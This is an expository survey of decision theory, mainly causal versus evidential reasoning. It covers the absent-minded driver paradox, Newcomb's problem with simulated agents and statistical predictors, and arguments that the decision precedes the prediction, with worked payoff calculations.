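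The stable policy matches the best one because the driver weighs the same gains and losses on the road as he does when planning. As *p* rises, V(*p*) changes at the rate 4 − 6*p*, which is the sum of two parts. Continuing at the first exit, rather than leaving, gains him 4 − 3*p*. Continuing at the second loses him 3, and he gets there with probability *p*, so the second part is −3*p*. On the road, he adds the same two parts and divides by 1 + *p*, because the frequency rule weights each exit by how often he reaches it. At the best policy the sum is zero, so he is indifferent between continuing and leaving. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in their original paper that a best policy is stable in this sense in every finite problem with a single forgetful agent.

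Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) do not think this settles the matter. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they note that their critics had called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". They find it just as mysterious that a man should treat a change of mind as a single exception when he knows that he may soon face an identical choice. The critics' assumption that a change of mind affects only one exit is most natural for a company that posts a different employee at each exit and gives both the same instructions. An employee who disobeys does not change what her colleague will do, but a driver who talks himself into leaving the highway at one exit may well do the same at the other.

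The reply also describes a test in which a computer program tells the driver the rational probability of continuing. At each exit he may press Y to follow its advice, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability *r* from then on. Piccione and Rubinstein expect a rational driver to press Y whatever *r* is. But if the advice is 2/3, and he assumes that he pressed Y at any earlier exit, pressing N has a higher expected value than pressing Y for every *r* between 0 and 2/3.

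The test is less damaging than it looks, because the offer changes the problem, and the advice to continue with probability 2/3 was right for the trip without the offer. A program that the driver installs at the first exit is still running at the second, so it makes up for some of his forgetfulness. If *r* is 1/3, the best policy, judged from the bar, is to press N a quarter of the time. Its expected payoff is 1.375, slightly more than the 4/3 he can expect without the offer.

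### What an evidential driver should believe

The driver who resets both exits supposes that the probability he picks now will also apply at a later exit, but he does not let it affect how likely he thinks it is that he has passed an earlier one. A consistent evidential theorist would let it affect both judgments, because a driver who rarely continues is probably still at the first exit.

With the frequency rule, however, this reasoning fails. A driver who passes the first exit faces the choice twice, so the rule counts that trip's result twice. Under EDT, the value of each *p* would then be 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. Evaluated from the bar, that policy is worth only 1.28.

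Piccione and Rubinstein describe another rule, which they also find reasonable. The driver gives each possible trip the probability it had in the bar, and divides this equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. If *p* is 2/3, he leaves at the first exit on a third of his trips and reaches both exits on the other two thirds. The first exit therefore gets a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, compared with 3/5 under the frequency rule. The shares for each trip add up to its original probability, so a driver on the road gives every policy the value it had in the bar. EDT then recommends continuing with probability 2/3.

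Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern made this observation about values in a response to the puzzle. They were troubled that, under the frequency rule, a driver would accept 4/3 to call off the trip while in the bar but refuse the same offer at an exit, where he values the trip at 8/5.

Each rule leads to the best policy with only one of the two theories. The table gives the probability of continuing that the driver would settle on, with its value as judged from the bar in brackets.

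| | Frequency rule | Equal shares for each exit on a trip |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, controlling only the present exit | 0.67 (1.33) | 0.74 (1.32) |
| EDT, treating the probability as evidence about both exits | 0.53 (1.28) | 0.67 (1.33) |

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the rule of equal shares can lead a person to accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a driver always continues, and a fair coin decides whether he passes one exit (heads) or two (tails). Under this rule, he gives heads a probability of one half whenever he reaches an exit. At each exit, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. The bet looks favourable each time, but after tails he takes it twice and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents on average. An evidential driver refuses the bet because he treats accepting it now as evidence that he accepts it at the other exit too, and therefore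 counts the full $2 loss.

### Policies that are stable but not best

So far the best policy has also been the only stable one, at least when CDT goes with the frequency rule. Now suppose that the first exit is worth 1 to the driver, the second 0 and the motel 2. A policy of continuing with probability *p* is worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*², so the best policy is always to continue. But three policies are stable:

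| Probability of continuing | Value from the bar | Why he does not depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | He must be at the first exit. If he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0. |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Leaving and continuing are both worth 0.8. |
| 1 | 2 | Continuing leads to the motel from either exit. |

Continuing with probability 1/4 is the worst policy, yet it passes the test. The test considers changing the choice on only one occasion at a time, and a driver who always leaves can do better only by changing what he does at both exits. A best policy must pass because no change improves it, but a policy far from the best can also pass.

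According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, Aumann and colleagues accept this limit. They say the driver can coordinate his choices only in the bar, at the planning stage. On their account, judging each decision at its own time lets him keep a good plan but does not help him find one. EDT with equal shares does better because it ranks the three policies by their value from the bar and picks the last.

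Dropping the planning stage creates a further difficulty. Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the original problem as a game between two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. If both continue with probability 2/3, neither has a reason to change. But the same is true if one agent always leaves and the other always continues, which gives them an average payoff of 2. The driver cannot get this payoff, because he would need to know which agent he was.

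### The agent who might be a simulation

The forgetful driver and Newcomb's agent have something in common if the predictor makes his prediction by running a detailed simulation of her. She then makes the same choice twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, and cannot tell which occasion this is. Cooper and colleagues work out what CDT recommends if she considers the two equally likely. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which adds $1,000,000. In reality it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

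0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Her probability of being simulated need not be anywhere near one half. One-boxing wins as soon as it is above 1 in 1,001.

This argument uses only ordinary causes, since the simulation happens before the box is filled. But it assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. A selfish agent, like the one in Dai's comment on the bomb, has no such reason to one-box.

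The argument also applies when both boxes are transparent, provided that the predictor simulates her seeing a full box. If she expects to take both boxes and sees a million dollars, she should be almost certain that she is in the simulation, because the predictor would have left the real box empty. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates her being told that it landed tails. When she hears this, she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as the policy's value before the toss. She reaches the updateless answer because she doubts that the coin landed tails, so she doesn't need to care about a possibility she has ruled out.

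A less reliable predictor brings back the question of which rule she should use for her beliefs. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who tosses a coin. After tails he simulates her and acts on the result, and after heads he fills the box at random, so he is right 75% of the time. By the frequency rule, which philosophers call *thirding* after a related puzzle about a woman who forgets being woken, the probability that she is in the simulation is 1/3. By the rule of equal shares, or *halfing*, it is 1/4. With a prize of a million, CDT recommends one-boxing under either rule. If the prize is only $2,500, one-boxing is still the better policy, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for two-boxing. A causal theorist who uses thirding takes one box, but one who uses halfing takes both.

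### Predictors who simulate nobody

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends to cases where a predictor relies on a questionnaire or a brain scan. They describe a problem using *dependence functions*, which specify how each predictor, twin or other part of the environment will behave for every policy the agent might have. They then look for beliefs about her location that make the best policy stable under CDT.

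In their main example, the identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora will take a drug that stops her forming memories, and will make the choice twice. If she testifies either time, that counts as testifying. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora stays silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
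| Dorothea stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea believes that if she stays silent with probability *p*, her twin will stay silent each time with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora does not simulate anyone, but she would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Theodora chooses twice, so this model contains six simulations and one real Dorothea. Dorothea therefore gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of the simulations. Three policies are then stable:

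| Probability of staying silent | Dorothea's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy open to her, and the second is the worst.

Cooper and colleagues prove several results of this kind. A model with a fixed number of simulations reproduces the dependence exactly only if the function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the function is continuous, so that small changes in the agent's policy never cause a sudden jump, a series of models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and their best policies approach the best policy for the real problem. If the function is also differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere, the agent does not need an explicit model. She can weight each part of the environment by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy, and every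 best policy is then stable.

These results require the random choices in different parts of the environment to be independent, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results can fail without this condition. They also prove that if the dependence has jumps, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs about the agent's location make the best policy stable. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being somewhere she is certain not to be.

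A simple case suggests why jumps cause trouble. Suppose an agent must say "heads" or "tails" and earns $1 for saying "heads". A predictor who can read her policy pays her a $100 prize if her probability of saying "heads" is exactly one half, and nothing otherwise. Her best policy is to toss a coin. This is stable only if she is indifferent between the two words. Since "heads" earns her an extra dollar, she would have to believe that she might be the prediction, and that saying "tails" there would help her win the prize. Beliefs that balance a $100 prize against the dollar would not balance a $200 prize, and Cooper and colleagues do not allow beliefs about location to depend on the payoffs.

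Even where the method works, it can require peculiar beliefs. If twins wear shoes of different colours, each may have to assign some probability to being the other even while looking at her own shoes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, including a prediction in someone's mind. But their definition covers anything whose state her policy gives her evidence about. That seems to include a gene correlated with her choices, and she can hardly believe that she might be a gene. In such cases the beliefs seem to be adopted just to make CDT's formula produce EDT's ranking of policies, since the only argument for them is that they lead to the right policy.

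### When the method of prediction matters

Neal applies the simulation argument only to predictors who actually simulate people's thoughts. He thinks philosophers have failed to agree on Newcomb's problem because they have not asked how the predictor works. With present-day methods, a predictor could use statistical patterns, such as those in people's ages and the courses they have taken, to predict well enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Neal describes such set-ups in detail and says that only practical, ethical and financial obstacles make them unlikely. He agrees with CDT that a participant in one should take both boxes, because she knows that she is not a table of statistics.

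Neal argues that near-perfect prediction could be achieved only by simulating the participant's thinking, which may never be possible. On the functionalist view that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like hers. She could not know whether she was the participant or the simulation, so CDT would recommend one-boxing. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem.

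His view explains why some people find one-boxing obvious when they imagine an infallible predictor but not when they imagine a psychologist with a questionnaire. It also means that CDT sometimes does not lead to the policy that EDT ranks first. With a statistical predictor who is right 60% of the time, a policy of one-boxing is worth $600,000 on average and two-boxing $401,000, yet Neal's participant takes both boxes. But if the predictor looks only at her age and schooling, a theory that ranks policies by their effects also ranks two-boxing first, as in Sjölander's model.

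Neal adds that if simulations sometimes make mistakes and the predictor runs several, the participant may do best by choosing at random. Suppose the predictor runs 101 simulations, each of which reproduces her choice 90% of the time, and fills the box if most of them take one box. If she takes both boxes with probability 0.2, each simulation takes one box with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The chance that fewer than half do so is well below one in a million, so she still gets the $1,000,000 almost every time. She also gets the extra $1,000 one time in five, so this policy earns her about $200 more on average than always taking one box.

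Neal treats the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election as similar to his statistical cases, so he recommends defecting and staying at home, assuming, as is usual, that people lack the other motives they have in real life. He thinks that Newcomb insurance, in which the agent also bets on the predictor's success, is possible only with simulations. CDT's recommendation may then keep changing as the agent deliberates, but he argues that reasonable ways of resolving this lead to a sensible choice.

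### Deciding before the prediction

Other writers argue for one-boxing without relying on doubt about who the agent is. They place her decision at a time when it could still influence the predictor. Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2012 that a rational person has already decided to take one box when the predictor examines her, and that this decision causes both the prediction and her later act. He made the decision itself the common cause because two-boxers have a familiar reply if the cause is only an earlier trait. An agent who was aware of what she intended might then learn nothing more about the prediction from her act. Spohn admitted that being decided "without ever having reflected on the matter" sounds strange, and called this the only weak part of his account.

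Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair it by describing the decision as a process that runs from the predictor's interview to the moment when the agent takes the boxes. A rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, so her state of mind at the interview shapes both the prediction and the choice.

Viger and colleagues compare this to a golf swing. By the time a golfer follows through, the ball is already in the air, but instructors insist on the follow-through because a player cannot hit the ball properly without it. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop as soon as the club has met the ball, because following through cannot change the shot, whether it was good or bad. They predict that she will hit one bad shot after another, since she cannot perform half a swing on its own.

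Viger and colleagues agree that some players should take both boxes. Suppose the agent falls ill and sends a friend whom the predictor has never examined. The friend's choice has no connection with the prediction, so she should take the extra $1,000. They object that the dominance argument gives the agent and the friend the same advice for the same reason, as if the predictor made no difference.

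Neal objects that both accounts conflict with common sense. People can reconsider a view they have long held and reach a quite different conclusion, even if they first think about the question after the prediction. Viger and colleagues allow that the agent may change her mind several times, but say that the predictor will have seen signs of that too. If she tries to persuade herself to be a one-boxer and then switch at the last moment, he will usually leave the box empty.

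This reply explains how the predictor can remain accurate, but it does not answer the two-boxer's objection that the agent can no longer change what the predictor saw. Viger and colleagues concede that the final choice neither puts the money in the box nor makes the agent the kind of person who impressed the predictor. In the golf example, the player decides how to swing before she hits the ball. If she could somehow stop her arms after that, without having been disposed to do so, the ball would fly just as well. Their argument is good advice for someone on her way to the interview, but CDT already recommends the same thing at that point.

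It is also unclear which decisions should count as long processes. In Nozick's case about heredity, a gene causes both an early death and a tendency towards scholarship, so a man's choice of career and his life expectancy have a common cause, as in Newcomb's problem. Viger and colleagues could answer that a gene is not part of anybody's reasoning, whereas the agent's rational character is. But the gene produced the man's taste for scholarship, which may well be part of his reasoning. They acknowledge that other cases with common causes may need the same treatment as Newcomb's problem, but give no general account of which ones do. Without one, the man could regard an academic career as the last stage of a process that began before he was born, and choose baseball instead.
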